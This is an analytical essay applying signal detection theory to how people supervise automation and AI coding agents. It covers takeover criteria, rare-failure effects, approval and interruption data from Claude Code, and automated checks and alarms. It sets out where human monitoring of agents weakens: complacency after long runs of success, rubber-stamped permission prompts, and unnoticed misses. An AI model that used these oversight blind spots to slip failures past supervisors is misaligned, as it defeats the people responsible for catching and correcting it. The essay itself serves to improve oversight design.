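The effort of taking over increases the loss from interrupting sound automation and reduces the gain from catching a failure. Suppose a takeover requires five minutes of work and does no other harm, while a missed failure wastes 19 minutes. Counting the five minutes only for needless takeovers would give k* = 1.80 and a hit rate of 58%. Counting them for justified takeovers as well raises k* to 1.96 and lowers the hit rate to 52%. If the effort reached 19 minutes, no takeover would be worth making. Taking over too late to prevent all the harm also raises the criterion, because it reduces the gain from catching the failure.

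The formula assumes that costs add up across decisions, but some scoring schemes deliberately avoid this. In their tests of AI-assisted work, Peh and colleagues cap the mark after a serious failure instead of deducting points. A candidate whose mark is already capped has less to lose from a second serious mistake.

### Why a "biased" criterion can be right

The midpoint is the best criterion only when beta* equals 1, as it does with a 5% failure rate and a 19 to 1 cost ratio. A criterion elsewhere is therefore not always a fault, even though it is called "response bias". *Affective Bias Through the Lens of Signal Detection Theory* compares the observer's criterion with the best one for that observer's sensitivity, which is a better test for mistakes than distance from the midpoint.

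The second supervisor in the earlier comparison, with d' = 2 and k = 2, caught only half of the failures and had a beta of 7.4. At a failure rate of 5%, that beta is the best value if a missed failure costs about 2.6 times as much as a needless takeover. If a missed failure costs 19 times as much, this supervisor's errors cost 497 units per 1,000 decisions, compared with 301 at the best criterion. The record of hits and needless takeovers is the same in both cases, so we can't tell from it whether the supervisor was too strict.

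We can use the formula in reverse, to infer from a supervisor's criterion how much they care about each error, only if people choose the best criterion for the costs they face. Experiments suggest that they usually don't.

### How far people move their criterion

Since the 1960s, experimenters have tested this by paying people more for one kind of correct answer than for the other. People usually move their criterion in the right direction but not far enough. Researchers call this conservatism. The word refers to the small shift, so a "conservative" supervisor may be too strict or too lenient.

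In an experiment Alice Healy and Michael Kubovy published in 1981, participants saw five-digit numbers that stood for people's heights and judged whether each was a man's or a woman's. The two distributions overlapped heavily (d' = 1). Healy and Kubovy varied how common each category was, the payoff for each correct answer, or both. In every case, participants chose criteria between the neutral point and the best one. They came closer to the best criterion when the frequencies were unequal than when the payoffs were, even where the formula gave the same criterion for both.

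Zheng, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Type-1 and type-2 decisions feature computational noise of similar magnitude*, found the same pattern in a much larger group. They recruited 319 people online, showed them two squares for 0.3 seconds and asked which contained more dots. In some conditions, a correct answer earned three points on one side and one point on the other. To earn the most points, participants should have chosen the low-paying side only when it was at least three times as likely as the other to be correct, which put the best criterion about 0.7 from neutral. The median participant moved it by only 0.19 to 0.30, depending on the side and on whether the payoffs appeared before or after the squares. When told instead that one side was three times as likely to be correct, participants made about three quarters of the best shift.

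Zheng and colleagues gave no feedback after each trial, so participants had little chance to discover that a larger shift would increase their payoff. Experience may help people find it. In *Stimulus uncertainty and relative reward rates determine adaptive responding in perceptual decision-making*, de la Cuesta-Ferrer, Koß and colleagues (2025) found that rats and pigeons learning from rewards settled on criteria that maximised their total reward. So conservatism, though common in human experiments, isn't an inevitable result of learning from payoffs.

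### Why the shifts are too small

One explanation is that a better criterion often brings little extra reward. *Costs and Payoffs in Perceptual Research* (1973) argues that payoffs in this kind of experiment have flat maxima, meaning they change very little near the best criterion. This could mislead a supervisor. In the running example, raising the cost of a missed failure from 19 to 100 moves the best criterion from k = 1 to k = 0.17.

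| Supervisor's response | k | Expected cost per 1,000 decisions |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 1.00 | 944 |
| A third of the best shift | 0.72 | 727 |
| The full shift | 0.17 | 579 |

The first third of the shift in the criterion achieves about 60% of the saving. Each further step saves less, and the supervisor has to notice the difference in a record where failures are rare and results depend heavily on chance. So they could easily stop before completing the shift.

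W. Todd Maddox and Corey Bohil proposed another explanation in 1998, that people care about being right as well as about being paid. When payoffs are unequal, earning the most money requires giving more wrong answers. When frequencies are unequal but payoffs are equal, the same criterion gives the most money and the most correct answers. Caring about accuracy would therefore make people shift their criterion less only in the payoff conditions, where the observed shifts are smaller.

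In a later experiment, eight people sorted dots into two categories by their position on a screen, and a correct answer earned three cents for one category and one cent for the other. The beta that would earn the most money was 3. The median beta was about 1.4 when the categories were hard to tell apart (d' = 1) and about 2.3 when they were easier (d' = 2.16). The flat-maximum explanation predicts this improvement because payoffs change more steeply with the criterion at the higher d'. The taste for accuracy also predicts it, because earning the most money meant giving up 8 percentage points of accuracy in the hard version and only 3 in the easy one. Individual betas varied widely, from 0.7 to 8.9 in the hard version.

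Another experiment, which varied the feedback, separates the two explanations better. After each trial, some participants learned which answer had been correct, and others learned which answer an ideal decision-maker would have given. Feedback about the ideal answer improved participants' criteria when payoffs were unequal but not when frequencies were. This fits the idea that ordinary feedback encourages people to aim for accuracy. If the same applies to supervisors, telling them after each takeover whether the robot had been failing could make their criteria too strict. It might be better to tell them whether taking over was reasonable given what they could see at the time.

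People may also misjudge the task. *Dubious decision evidence and criterion flexibility in recognition memory* describes a model that traces poor criteria to wrong estimates of the frequencies, the payoffs or the similarity of the two categories. A wrong estimate of similarity could produce conservatism on its own. With beta* = 3 and d' = 1, the criterion should be 1.10 from the midpoint, but someone who believed their d' was 2 would move it only 0.55. This mistake can't fully explain the conservatism, because it would shrink the response to unequal frequencies just as much.

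Ackermann and Landy (2015), in *Suboptimal decision criteria are predicted by subjectively weighted probabilities and rewards*, tested whether people's shifts are optimal given how they actually value money. They had people choose between lotteries to measure how each person weighted probabilities and dollar amounts. The same people then looked for a faint target in one of two places, with unequal probabilities and rewards. Their criteria were not close to optimal even by their own subjective values. The best predictor of a person's criterion was how steeply their subjective gain rose as the criterion moved away from neutral. This suggests that people start from neutral and move according to how much they seem likely to gain from the first steps, which is close to the flat-maximum explanation.

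These explanations are compatible, and none of them covers all the results. Whatever the cause, an organisation that changes the costs of errors shouldn't expect supervisors to shift their criterion all the way to k*.

### Payoffs in inspection and automated work

Lacson, Gonzalez and Madhavan (2008), in *Framing and Context Effects in Visual Search Training*, used a task much closer to real supervision. Ninety people looked at cluttered images, some for weapons in X-rays of luggage and others for fruit among vegetables. They saw each image for three seconds and decided whether to search the bag or let it pass. One image in five contained a target, and points determined a bonus of up to $7.

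Lacson and colleagues gave three groups different payoffs. The first group earned one point for every correct answer and lost one for every error. The second earned 350 points for finding a target and lost 50 for missing one, while the third earned 50 for finding a target and lost 350 for missing one. Both of these groups lost 24 points for a needless search. The difference between finding and missing a target was 400 points in each group, so the best criterion was the same for both. The criteria are reported as the natural logarithm of beta.

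| Payoffs | Best ln(beta) | Observed ln(beta) | d' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1.39 | 1.71 | 2.35 |
| Large reward for finding a target | −1.39 | 1.55 | 2.31 |
| Large penalty for missing a target | −1.39 | 1.03 | 1.94 |

The large reward did not significantly shift the criterion. The large penalty did, but only by about a quarter of the optimal amount. The best criterion for that group was lenient, but they stayed strict. The results were similar the next day, when participants searched for new targets without seeing any points. People looking for weapons were more lenient than people looking for fruit, even though the payoffs were the same.

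The penalty may not have helped people find more targets. The group averages imply that both groups had a hit rate of about 67%, and that the equal-payoff group searched 3% of harmless images and the penalty group 7%. With the best criterion, the penalty group would have had a hit rate of about 95% and searched about 40% of harmless images. Lacson and colleagues suggest that sensitivity fell because participants chose to search even when the odds favoured letting the bag pass. Alternatively, targets may have varied more than harmless images, which would make d' look lower at a more lenient criterion.

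Penalties also had more effect than rewards in *The Effects of Values and Costs on the Detection and Identification*, a study of people listening for signals over a long period. Raising the penalties for misses and false detections changed their criterion but not their sensitivity, while raising the reward for a correct detection had no effect. The results of these two experiments conflict with the formula, under which a reward for hits and an equal penalty for misses should have the same effect.

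There is less evidence about people who work with automation. In two laboratory experiments, Douer and Meyer gave participants a classification task and help from automated classifiers of varying quality. Participants' contribution to the decisions correlated strongly with a rational model's predictions, except that participants with poor ability relied too little on a much better classifier. *Identifying Inefficient Strategies in Automation-Aided Signal Detection* (2022) notes that earlier research had suggested another kind of conservatism, in which people adjust their criterion after an automated diagnosis but by less than they should.

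Bartlett (2018), in *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use*, tested whether people work better with an aid whose criterion matches their own. Participants did a baggage-screening task alone or with an aid that was right 95% of the time, and Bartlett varied their response bias and the aid's independently. Contrary to earlier findings, the aid's false alarms did not harm performance more than its misses did.

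### Costs that fall on the supervisor

In these experiments, the experimenter sets the payoffs. At work, a supervisor also has personal reasons not to take over. Doing so requires effort, interrupts other work, and may annoy a manager if it proves needless, but the harm from a missed failure may fall mostly on a customer or the system's owner.

These pressures can conflict in banks. Douer and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, recount how the Swiss bank UBS lost over $2 billion to unauthorised trading in 2011 after failing to act on a warning from its internal systems. Its chief executive and the co-heads of its equities business resigned. Staff who handle fraud alerts know that missing a real case can be a disaster, but also that most systems flag many honest transactions. Fear of losing a superior's trust, or of damaging their own status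 and reputation, can make them less likely to act on an alert.

The formula shows how far such private costs can move the criterion. Suppose a robot's owner loses 19 units for each missed failure and 1 unit for each needless takeover. The failure rate is 5%, and the supervisor has d' = 2 and chooses the best criterion for the costs they personally feel. The last column counts only the owner's losses.

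| Costs the supervisor feels | k | Failures caught (of 50) | Needless takeovers (of 950) | Owner's cost per 1,000 decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same as the owner's | 1.00 | 42 | 151 | 301 |
| The owner's, plus 2 units of effort per takeover | 1.60 | 33 | 52 | 381 |
| The owner's, plus 4 units of blame per needless takeover | 1.80 | 29 | 34 | 435 |
| The owner's, but only a tenth of the cost of missed failures | 2.15 | 22 | 15 | 547 |
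| The owner's, plus 81 units of blame per missed failure | 0.17 | 48 | 411 | 443 |

All five supervisors recognise failures equally well and respond sensibly to their own costs, so training them to recognise failures better would not remove the conflict. Some of the testers who let dangerous commands through in Anthropic's experiment may have been in the fourth supervisor's position, since someone hired for a test may have less to lose from a damaged system than its owner.

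An owner who pays for the supervisor's time should include the supervisor's effort when calculating k*. The second supervisor's criterion may then be the right one for the owner. Blame is different because it often harms the supervisor without saving the owner anything.

Private costs can also change from hour to hour. A supervisor with nothing else to do might use k = 1 but raise it to 1.6 when a takeover would interrupt urgent work. Their hit rate would then drop from 84% to 65%, even if they watched the robot just as carefully.

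One way to reduce the conflict is to let the supervisor check before deciding. Wiczorek, Balaud and Manzey studied operators with other tasks who could check whether an alarm was valid, and considered how the cost of checking affected performance, in *Investigating benefits of likelihood alarm systems in presence of alarm validity information*. In the running example, suppose a check costs 0.2 units and always reveals the truth. The supervisor should then hold back when x is below 0.20, check when it is between 0.20 and 3.17, and take over without checking above that. They would check about 440 of 1,000 decisions, miss about 2 failures and make about one needless takeover. The total cost would fall from 301 to about 123. Real checks are less reliable than this, and a supervisor who finds them tedious will treat each one as costing more than 0.2.

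The owner could instead try to offset private costs with penalties, but these may have to be large. Effort of 2 units per takeover triples the cost of a needless takeover, from 1 to 3. To bring the criterion back to k = 1, the gain from catching a failure must also triple, from 19 to 57. Since the supervisor also spends 2 units of effort on each justified takeover, a missed failure has to cost them 59 units, which means an extra penalty of 40. Even that may not be enough, since participants in Lacson and colleagues' experiment shifted their criterion only a quarter as far as a heavy penalty warranted. Making takeovers easier seems the better first step, because it removes the cause of the strict criterion and doesn't depend on how people respond to penalties.

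## How rare failures shift the criterion

An owner can also change a supervisor's criterion by improving the automation, even if the penalties for errors stay the same. The best criterion depends on (1 − p)/p, the odds that the automation is sound, where p is the probability of failure. As failures become rarer, a sensible supervisor requires stronger evidence before overriding and so becomes more likely to miss any given failure.

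### A tenfold fall in the failure rate

Suppose engineers improve the robot in the running example so that it fails in 0.5% of decisions instead of 5%. The supervisor still has d' = 2, and a missed failure still costs 19 times as much as a needless takeover. The formula now gives

beta* = (0.995 / 0.005) × (1 / 19) = 10.5

k* = 1 + ln(10.5) / 2 = 2.17

The table shows what happens in 10,000 decisions if the supervisor always uses the best criterion.

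| Failure rate | k* | Failures | Missed failures | Share of failures missed | Needless takeovers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.00 | 500 | 79 | 16% | 1,507 |
| 2% | 1.47 | 200 | 60 | 30% | 689 |
| 1% | 1.83 | 100 | 43 | 43% | 336 |
| 0.5% | 2.17 | 50 | 28 | 57% | 148 |
| 0.1% | 2.98 | 10 | 8 | 84% | 14 |

When the failure rate falls tenfold, from 5% to 0.5%, missed failures fall only from 79 to 28. The supervisor is just as able as before and is making the best possible use of the evidence. Keeping the old criterion of k = 1 would catch about 20 more failures but cause 1,431 more needless takeovers, or about 70 for each extra failure caught. That would be worthwhile only if a missed failure were more than 70 times as bad as a needless takeover.

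Rare failures lower the hit rate less when the supervisor is more sensitive to them. The same improvement in the robot lowers the hit rate at the optimal criterion from 69% to 3% for a supervisor with d' = 1, but only from 93% to 76% for one with d' = 3. Good evidence of failure therefore matters more on reliable automation, even though the supervisor needs it less often.

### Rare targets in visual search

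Most of the evidence on how people respond to rarity comes from visual search, in which they look for a target among other objects and report whether it is there. In the best-known experiment, which Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner published in 2005, people missed 7% of targets when half the displays contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when 1% did, according to Kunar (2022) in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*. Psychologists call this rise in misses the low-prevalence effect.

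Fleck and Mitroff, in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007), repeated the experiment with 20 people who looked for a tool among toys, birds, fruit and clothes. Half could reverse their previous answer by pressing a key during the next display.

| Displays with a target | Missed, Wolfe and colleagues | Missed, Fleck and Mitroff, no correction | Missed, Fleck and Mitroff, with correction |
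|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7% | 10% | 4% |
| 10% | 16% | 19% | 10% |
| 1% (Wolfe) or 2% | 30% | 31% | 10% |

As targets became rarer, people without the correction key also reported fewer targets that weren't there, on 0.70%, 0.22% and 0.06% of empty displays. These rates give a d' of 3.7 at all three frequencies, while c rises from 0.6 to 1.0 and then 1.4. The criterion therefore shifted with no loss of sensitivity, by about three quarters of the optimal shift given by the formula. The close match in d' is partly luck, since the three rates are based on only seven, four and six false reports.

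*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's criterion became stricter by an average of 1.80 standardised units, where researchers usually call 0.8 large. Sensitivity changed by an average of 0.13, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.11 to 0.37. Smaller studies tended to find larger criterion shifts, so selective publication may have inflated the 1.80 average, but it would have to be extreme to account for the whole effect.

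Wolfe and Van Wert (2010), in *Varying target prevalence reveals two dissociable decision criteria in visual search*, found that when targets were rare, people not only shifted their criterion but also spent less time on empty displays. They proposed two thresholds, one for how much evidence makes an object count as a target and another for how long to look before giving up. Kunar cites eye-tracking research in which people made fewer eye movements when targets were rare and more often failed to look at the target.

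Fleck and Mitroff think many misses are slips of the hand, made because people get so used to answering "absent" that they press that key before they can respond to a target they have noticed. When people could correct their answers, 94% of the corrections reversed a miss, which supports this explanation. But Kunar cites several later experiments in which people still missed targets more often when they were rare, even after the researchers had removed such slips. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* offers another explanation, that people disengage from the task more often when there is seldom anything to find.

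Giving up early and mind wandering can look like a strict criterion in the data. Suppose the supervisor in the running example ignores half of all decisions and judges the rest as before, with d' = 2 and c = 0. Their hit rate halves to 42% and their needless-takeover rate halves to 8%, which gives d' = 1.2 and c = 0.8. An analyst would conclude that the supervisor had become less sensitive and much stricter, although their judgement was unchanged whenever they looked. Paying them more for catching failures might make them look more often, but explaining how to weigh the evidence would not.

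Researchers disagree about how far the prevalence effect extends to professionals. Fleck and Mitroff point out that radiologists spend 30 to 90 seconds on a scan, while participants in their experiment spent under three seconds on each display. They also note that a large radiological study found no significant effect of prevalence. Kunar, however, describes a study in which researchers slipped a mammogram known to contain a cancer into a clinic's normal work, and trained readers missed the cancer 30% of the time. Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference between professionals and novices.

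Detection depends on how often each kind of target appears, as well as on how often targets appear overall. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, reports on a baggage-screening game with 78 kinds of illegal item. Players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A supervisor could therefore be alert to a robot's common failures, such as dropped parts, and still miss an unusual one.

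### Remedies, and what they cost

One remedy gives people short bursts of frequent targets. In experiments that Caruso and colleagues describe, Wolfe's group alternated long blocks that had few targets and no feedback with brief blocks that had many targets and feedback after every answer. People became more lenient and stayed that way when targets were rare again, apparently because they used the bursts to judge how common targets were. Other researchers got a similar result by falsely telling people that some of their correct "absent" answers were misses. In one mammography task, exaggerated feedback about misses made people too lenient.

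Caruso and colleagues found that honest feedback after every answer made people shift further towards strictness than no feedback did, probably because most of the feedback confirms that nothing was there. In an experiment on spotting road hazards, people showed the low-prevalence effect only when they received feedback. Without feedback, people who classify items one at a time sometimes become more lenient as the target category gets rarer, and count milder cases as targets. A supervisor who never receives feedback may therefore gradually change what they count as a failure.

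All these remedies shift the criterion, so they reduce misses but also increase needless takeovers. In the running example at a 0.5% failure rate, moving the supervisor back to k = 1 would do more harm than it prevented. Such remedies make sense when supervisors use a stricter criterion than the best one, or when the owner cares more about missed failures than the supervisors do. With false feedback, supervisors who discover the deception may also stop believing accurate warnings.

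It is better to give people more evidence or a second chance to use it. When Fleck and Mitroff gave people a key to correct their last response, misses of the rarest targets fell from 27% to 10%, with almost no false reports. Kunar notes that two people reading the same mammogram together were more sensitive than one, while two reading it separately found more cancers because the usual shift of criterion was smaller. The nearest equivalent to the correction key for someone supervising a robot would be a stop button that also lets them undo the robot's last action.

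Other attempts to reduce misses have been less successful. Penalising people for answering too fast slowed them down, but miss rates stayed fairly high. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that adding catch trials, test images that contain a target, did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each image.

### Computer marks on mammograms

Kunar studied whether a computer could act as the second reader. In each condition, untrained participants looked for cancers in 1,000 mammograms, 100 of which contained one. A computer aid drew a red box around suspicious areas. It marked 60 of the cancers correctly, put the box in the wrong place on 20 images with a cancer, and left the other 20 unmarked. It also marked 225 of the 900 healthy images.

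In earlier experiments of this kind, people found more cancers when the computer marked them correctly but missed many more when it marked the wrong place or nothing. Kunar calls this over-reliance. Some increase in misses is reasonable, though, because only 2.9% of the unmarked images in this set contained a cancer, compared with 10% of all images.

Kunar then changed when the marks appeared. People who searched the image themselves before any marks appeared missed fewer cancers overall than people who saw the marks at once, and made no more false reports. This suggests the second look added usable evidence. When the marks were optional, people asked for them on only 34% of images, so a helpful aid may do little if supervisors have to request it. People may also search less thoroughly at first because they expect the computer to catch what they miss. Kunar cites an eye-tracking study that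 found this, although in Kunar's own experiment the benefit was larger than any such loss.

### The believed failure rate

Supervisors don't know the true failure rate, so they have to set their criterion by the rate they believe. A simple model of how they learn it treats their initial belief as a record of past decisions. Suppose a new supervisor expects one failure in 20 decisions and gives that expectation as much weight as 20 decisions of experience. After n more decisions in which they notice f failures,

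believed p = (1 + f) / (20 + n)

After 180 decisions without noticing a failure, the supervisor believes the failure rate is 1 in 200, or 0.5%, and the best criterion for that belief is 2.17. They then have a 57% chance of missing the next failure. If they catch it, their estimate of the failure rate roughly doubles, and their chance of missing another falls to 43%. The first failure after a long run of success is therefore the hardest to catch, because the good record has led the supervisor to require more evidence before overriding.

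A supervisor who misses a failure and never learns of it will remember the case as another sound decision. When failures are common, these misses make little difference. If the true rate is 5%, a supervisor who counts only the failures they catch will settle on a believed rate of about 4.1% and catch 81% of failures. But if the true rate is 0.5%, a supervisor who catches 43% of failures will come to believe the rate is 0.22%. The best criterion for that rate catches only 28% of failures, which lowers the believed rate to 0.14%. The hit rate then drops to 21%, and both continue to fall. When failures are rare, undetected misses can therefore make a supervisor steadily more confident in automation that hasn't improved.

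Passi and Singh (2026) argue in *The Oversight Fallacy* that highly reliable AI agents can be harder to oversee than unreliable ones, because people become complacent and have more trouble noticing when something goes wrong.

Anthropic's permission experiment comes close to testing this, since each tester met one dangerous command among ordinary ones. Testers rejected about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. If d' stayed the same, k rose by 0.69. For a tester with d' = 2, a fourfold drop in the believed odds of danger would produce that rise. In the learning model, 50 sound decisions lower the believed rate from 1 in 20 to 1 in 70, which is nearly a fourfold drop in the odds.

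Either ordinary learning or testers no longer reading the prompts could therefore explain most of the decline. The testers who reached 50 prompts may also have been those who approved quickly from the start. Anthropic published the result to support replacing most prompts with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands regardless of session length.

Telling supervisors the failure rate may not stop them from missing rare failures. Before every set of 200 trials, Fleck and Mitroff showed people how common targets would be and warned them not to answer "absent" automatically, but people still missed 31% of the rarest targets. Under the formula, an accurate figure might not help, because knowing that failures are rare is a reason to set a strict criterion. *Self-Generated Expectations of Hazard Prevalence Affect Virtual Search and Rescue* reports that expectations affect search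 differently when they come from experience than when they come from instructions, so a stated rate may not simply replace what a supervisor has learned.

An accurate failure rate should be most useful to a supervisor who underestimates it. Someone who believes the rate is 0.1% when it is 0.5% will miss 84% of failures, compared with 57% if they knew the true rate. To give supervisors the true rate, the system's owner has to find the failures they missed, for example by auditing a sample of decisions in which nobody took over.

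### Approvals and interruptions of coding agents

Coding agents provide a record of how people supervise over months. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, which Anthropic published in February 2026, reports the figures for the trend among Claude Code users described earlier. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share is over 40%. But interruptions also become more common, rising from 5% of turns among users with about 10 sessions to around 9% among more experienced ones.

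If experienced users only required stronger evidence before taking over, they should interrupt less often. Anthropic's explanation is that they supervise differently. New users tend to approve each command, so they can reject a bad one before it runs and rarely need to interrupt. Experienced users more often turn approvals off, and can then step in only while the agent is working. Comparing interruption rates alone therefore leaves out many of the new users' takeovers.

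Many interruptions also have little to do with failure. Users most often interrupted to give the agent missing technical context or corrections (32%). But in 7% of interruptions they had already received enough help, in 7% they wanted to take the next step themselves, and in 5% they had changed their requirements.

Public records show less change. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) analysed almost 18,000 sessions from developers who had agreed to share their logs. In the Claude Code sessions, users interrupted 4.5% of turns, and the rate stayed stable over time. It also differed little between sessions in which the agent wrote nearly all the code and those in which people wrote some or all of it. Users objected far more often after the agent had finished. They corrected it, rejected its work or reported a failure after about 46% of prompts. The study tracked the interruption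 rate by calendar date, not by each user's experience, so its result doesn't contradict Anthropic's. But it does show that counting interruptions misses most of the ways users correct an agent.

Approval rates are just as hard to interpret, because a careful supervisor may also reject few commands. Claude Code users reject only 3% of permission prompts, which Anthropic takes as a sign that many are clicking without reading. But a supervisor with d' = 2 and a 19 to 1 cost ratio, using the best criterion, would also reject 3% of commands if about 0.8% of them were dangerous. That supervisor would catch about half the dangerous commands, far more than Anthropic's testers did, but the testers were not working on their own projects and may have been less sensitive.

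The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, which is better evidence that people apply different standards to different decisions. Plans may be wrong more often than commands, and users lose little by rejecting one because the work hasn't started. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) found a similar divide among 203 developers. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did so more often than those who didn't, so awareness of danger evidently doesn't guarantee a more lenient criterion for stepping in.

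There is some evidence that agents now fail less often. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on Anthropic staff's hardest tasks doubled, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. This 39% fall could come from fewer failures, a stricter criterion or both. In the running example, where most takeovers are needless, cutting the failure rate from 5% to 2% without changing k would reduce takeovers by only 11%. But if most of the staff's interventions were justified, fewer failures could account for nearly all of the fall.

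The usage data most clearly show a change in how users supervise agents. Agents have probably become more reliable too, but the data can't show whether users have also become stricter, because nobody has labelled which approved actions were failures. Since August 2026, the change has also been partly built into Claude Code, which now starts many users in a mode where an automated check reviews each action and sometimes asks the user about one it has blocked. Because the check has already flagged these actions, the failure rate among them should be much higher than among those in the old prompts, and users should need much less further evidence before saying no.

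## How alarms and their reliability shift the criterion

An automated check that flags an AI agent's actions is a kind of alarm, like a cockpit warning. It gives the supervisor a second source of evidence, which can also be wrong. The best response is usually to require less evidence of failure before overriding the agent when the alarm goes off, and more when it stays silent. The size of each shift depends on how often the alarm errs.

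### One criterion for alarms, another for silence

Robinson and Sorkin set out this idea in 1985 as the contingent-criterion model. The alarm has its own hit rate, H_A, the share of failures at which it goes off, and its own false-alarm rate, F_A, the share of sound cases at which it goes off. By Bayes' rule, an alarm multiplies the odds of failure by H_A / F_A, and silence multiplies them by (1 − H_A) / (1 − F_A). The best beta is inversely proportional to the odds of failure, so it becomes

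after an alarm: beta* × F_A / H_A

after silence: beta* × (1 − F_A) / (1 − H_A)

where beta* is the best value without an alarm.

Suppose the supervisor in the running example gets an alarm system that goes off at 90% of failures and 10% of sound decisions. Without the alarm system, beta* is 1 and the best k is 1. If the alarm goes off, beta* falls to 1/9 and the best k to −0.10. If the alarm doesn't go off, beta* rises to 9 and the best k to 2.10. The average sound robot gives evidence of 0, so after an alarm the supervisor should take over unless the robot looks slightly better than the average sound robot.

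| In 1,000 decisions | Failures | Failures caught | Sound decisions | Needless takeovers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 45 | 44 | 95 | 51 |
| Silence | 5 | 2 | 855 | 15 |

The overall rates are averages over alarms and silences, weighted by how often each occurs, as *Calculating Optimal d’ for Aided Conditions* explains:

H = H_A × Φ(d' − k_alarm) + (1 − H_A) × Φ(d' − k_silence)

F = F_A × Φ(−k_alarm) + (1 − F_A) × Φ(−k_silence)

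Here H is about 93% and F about 7%. The loss from errors is 133 units per 1,000 decisions, compared with 301 for the supervisor alone and 190 for someone who always obeys the alarm. But the supervisor catches only 46% of the failures that don't trigger the alarm, down from 84%. Of the roughly 67 needless takeovers, 51 happen at false alarms, so an agent trained on these takeovers would partly learn the alarm's mistakes.

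The combined d' is 2.95, although the alarm's own d' is 2.56 and the supervisor's is 2. Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, give an approximation for the highest combined sensitivity:

d' = √(d'_H² + d'_A² − 0.3 × d'_H × d'_A)

where d'_H is the person's sensitivity and d'_A the alarm's. The subtracted term reflects the information lost when the alarm reports only yes or no. A person with d' = 1 can reach about 1.3 with an equally good alarm, but only 1.08 with one whose d' is 0.5. If the alarm's d' is 2, the pair reaches 2.06, so the person adds almost nothing. An alarm and a supervisor therefore help each other most when they are about equally good.

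These figures assume that the alarm's errors are independent of the supervisor's, both among failures and among sound cases. Meyer and Kuchar warn that in practice the alarm and the supervisor often share information, which reduces the alarm's benefit. An alarm that only repeated the supervisor's evidence would provide no benefit.

The model also assumes that an alarm doesn't change how well people can tell signal from noise. Meyer and Kuchar describe an experiment that suggested people may have different ROC curves with and without an alarm, perhaps because they examine the situation more carefully after one.

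### Compliance and reliance

Joachim Meyer distinguished two responses to an alarm system in 2001. Compliance is acting when the alarm goes off, and reliance is refraining from action when it is silent. Researchers often measure them as the share of alarms or silences that people follow. But those shares also depend on how common failures are and on what people can see for themselves. Wiczorek and Meyer (2019), in *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, instead measure how far each person's criterion moves from where it was without the alarm:

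compliance = c without the aid − c after an alarm

reliance = c after silence − c without the aid

In the contingent-criterion model, the best criterion shift is ln(H_A / F_A) / d' for compliance and ln((1 − F_A) / (1 − H_A)) / d' for reliance. Both are 1.10 in the running example. With the same alarm, a supervisor with d' = 1 should shift twice as far as one with d' = 2 because their own evidence is weaker.

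Wiczorek and Meyer had 80 students sort products by length, first alone and then with one of two aids. The task was designed to give people a d' of about 1.7, between the weaker aid's 1.05 and the better aid's 2.6. People underused the better aid, and their confidence in their own work was about equal to their trust in the aid, although the aid was more accurate. Telling them after each decision whether they had been right increased their use of the better aid and the combined sensitivity of person and aid.

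People also followed the weaker aid, and feedback did not reduce this. Wiczorek and Meyer call this misuse because they think people should ignore an aid that is less sensitive than they are. That seems too strict, because if the aid's errors are independent of the person's, using it could raise the person's d' from 1.68 to about 1.84. The best compliance and reliance would then each be 0.50, and following the aid would be a mistake only if people shifted their criterion much further than that.

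Douer and Meyer report the distance between the criterion after an alarm and the criterion after silence, which is compliance plus reliance. In their first experiment, 60 students judged whether rectangles were defective, with help from two aids, one more accurate than the other.

| Person's d' | Aid's d' | Best distance | Observed distance | Best combined d' | Observed combined d' |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
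| 1 | 1 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 2.3 | 3.9 | 2.0 | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| 2.3 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| 2.3 | 2.3 | 1.7 | 1.1 | 3.0 | 2.6 |

The people mentioned earlier who were poor at the task and relied too little on a much better aid moved their criterion about half as far as they should have, and they ended up less accurate than the aid alone. The accurate people with the weaker aid moved their criterion the right distance on average but still lost some sensitivity, so shifting the criterion too little can't explain all of the loss.

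### What false alarms do to each

The formulas also show why false alarms should reduce compliance much more than reliance. The table compares the original alarm with two worse ones, for a supervisor with d' = 2.

| Alarm | H_A | F_A | Best compliance | Best reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90% | 10% | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| More false alarms | 90% | 30% | 0.55 | 0.97 |
| More misses | 70% | 10% | 0.97 | 0.55 |

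When an alarm often goes off for no reason, hearing it is weak evidence of failure, but its silence can still be strong evidence that all is well. Making the original alarm's threshold more lenient would produce more false alarms but fewer missed failures. At a false-alarm rate of 30%, its hit rate would be 98%, and the best reliance would rise to 1.76.

Experiments only partly support such a clean separation. *Navigating Imperfect Automation* (Schuler, 2024) reviews several in which people monitored for faults while doing another task. In a simulated flight task (Dixon and Wickens, 2006), false alarms mainly harmed the monitoring and misses mainly harmed the other tasks, as we would expect if people who distrust an alarm's silence keep checking the gauges themselves. However, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2007) compared an aid that made only false alarms with one that made only misses, both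 60% reliable, and found that misses reduced reliance but false alarms reduced both compliance and reliance. People with the false-alarm-prone aid did worse at their other task, tracking a target, than people with no aid.

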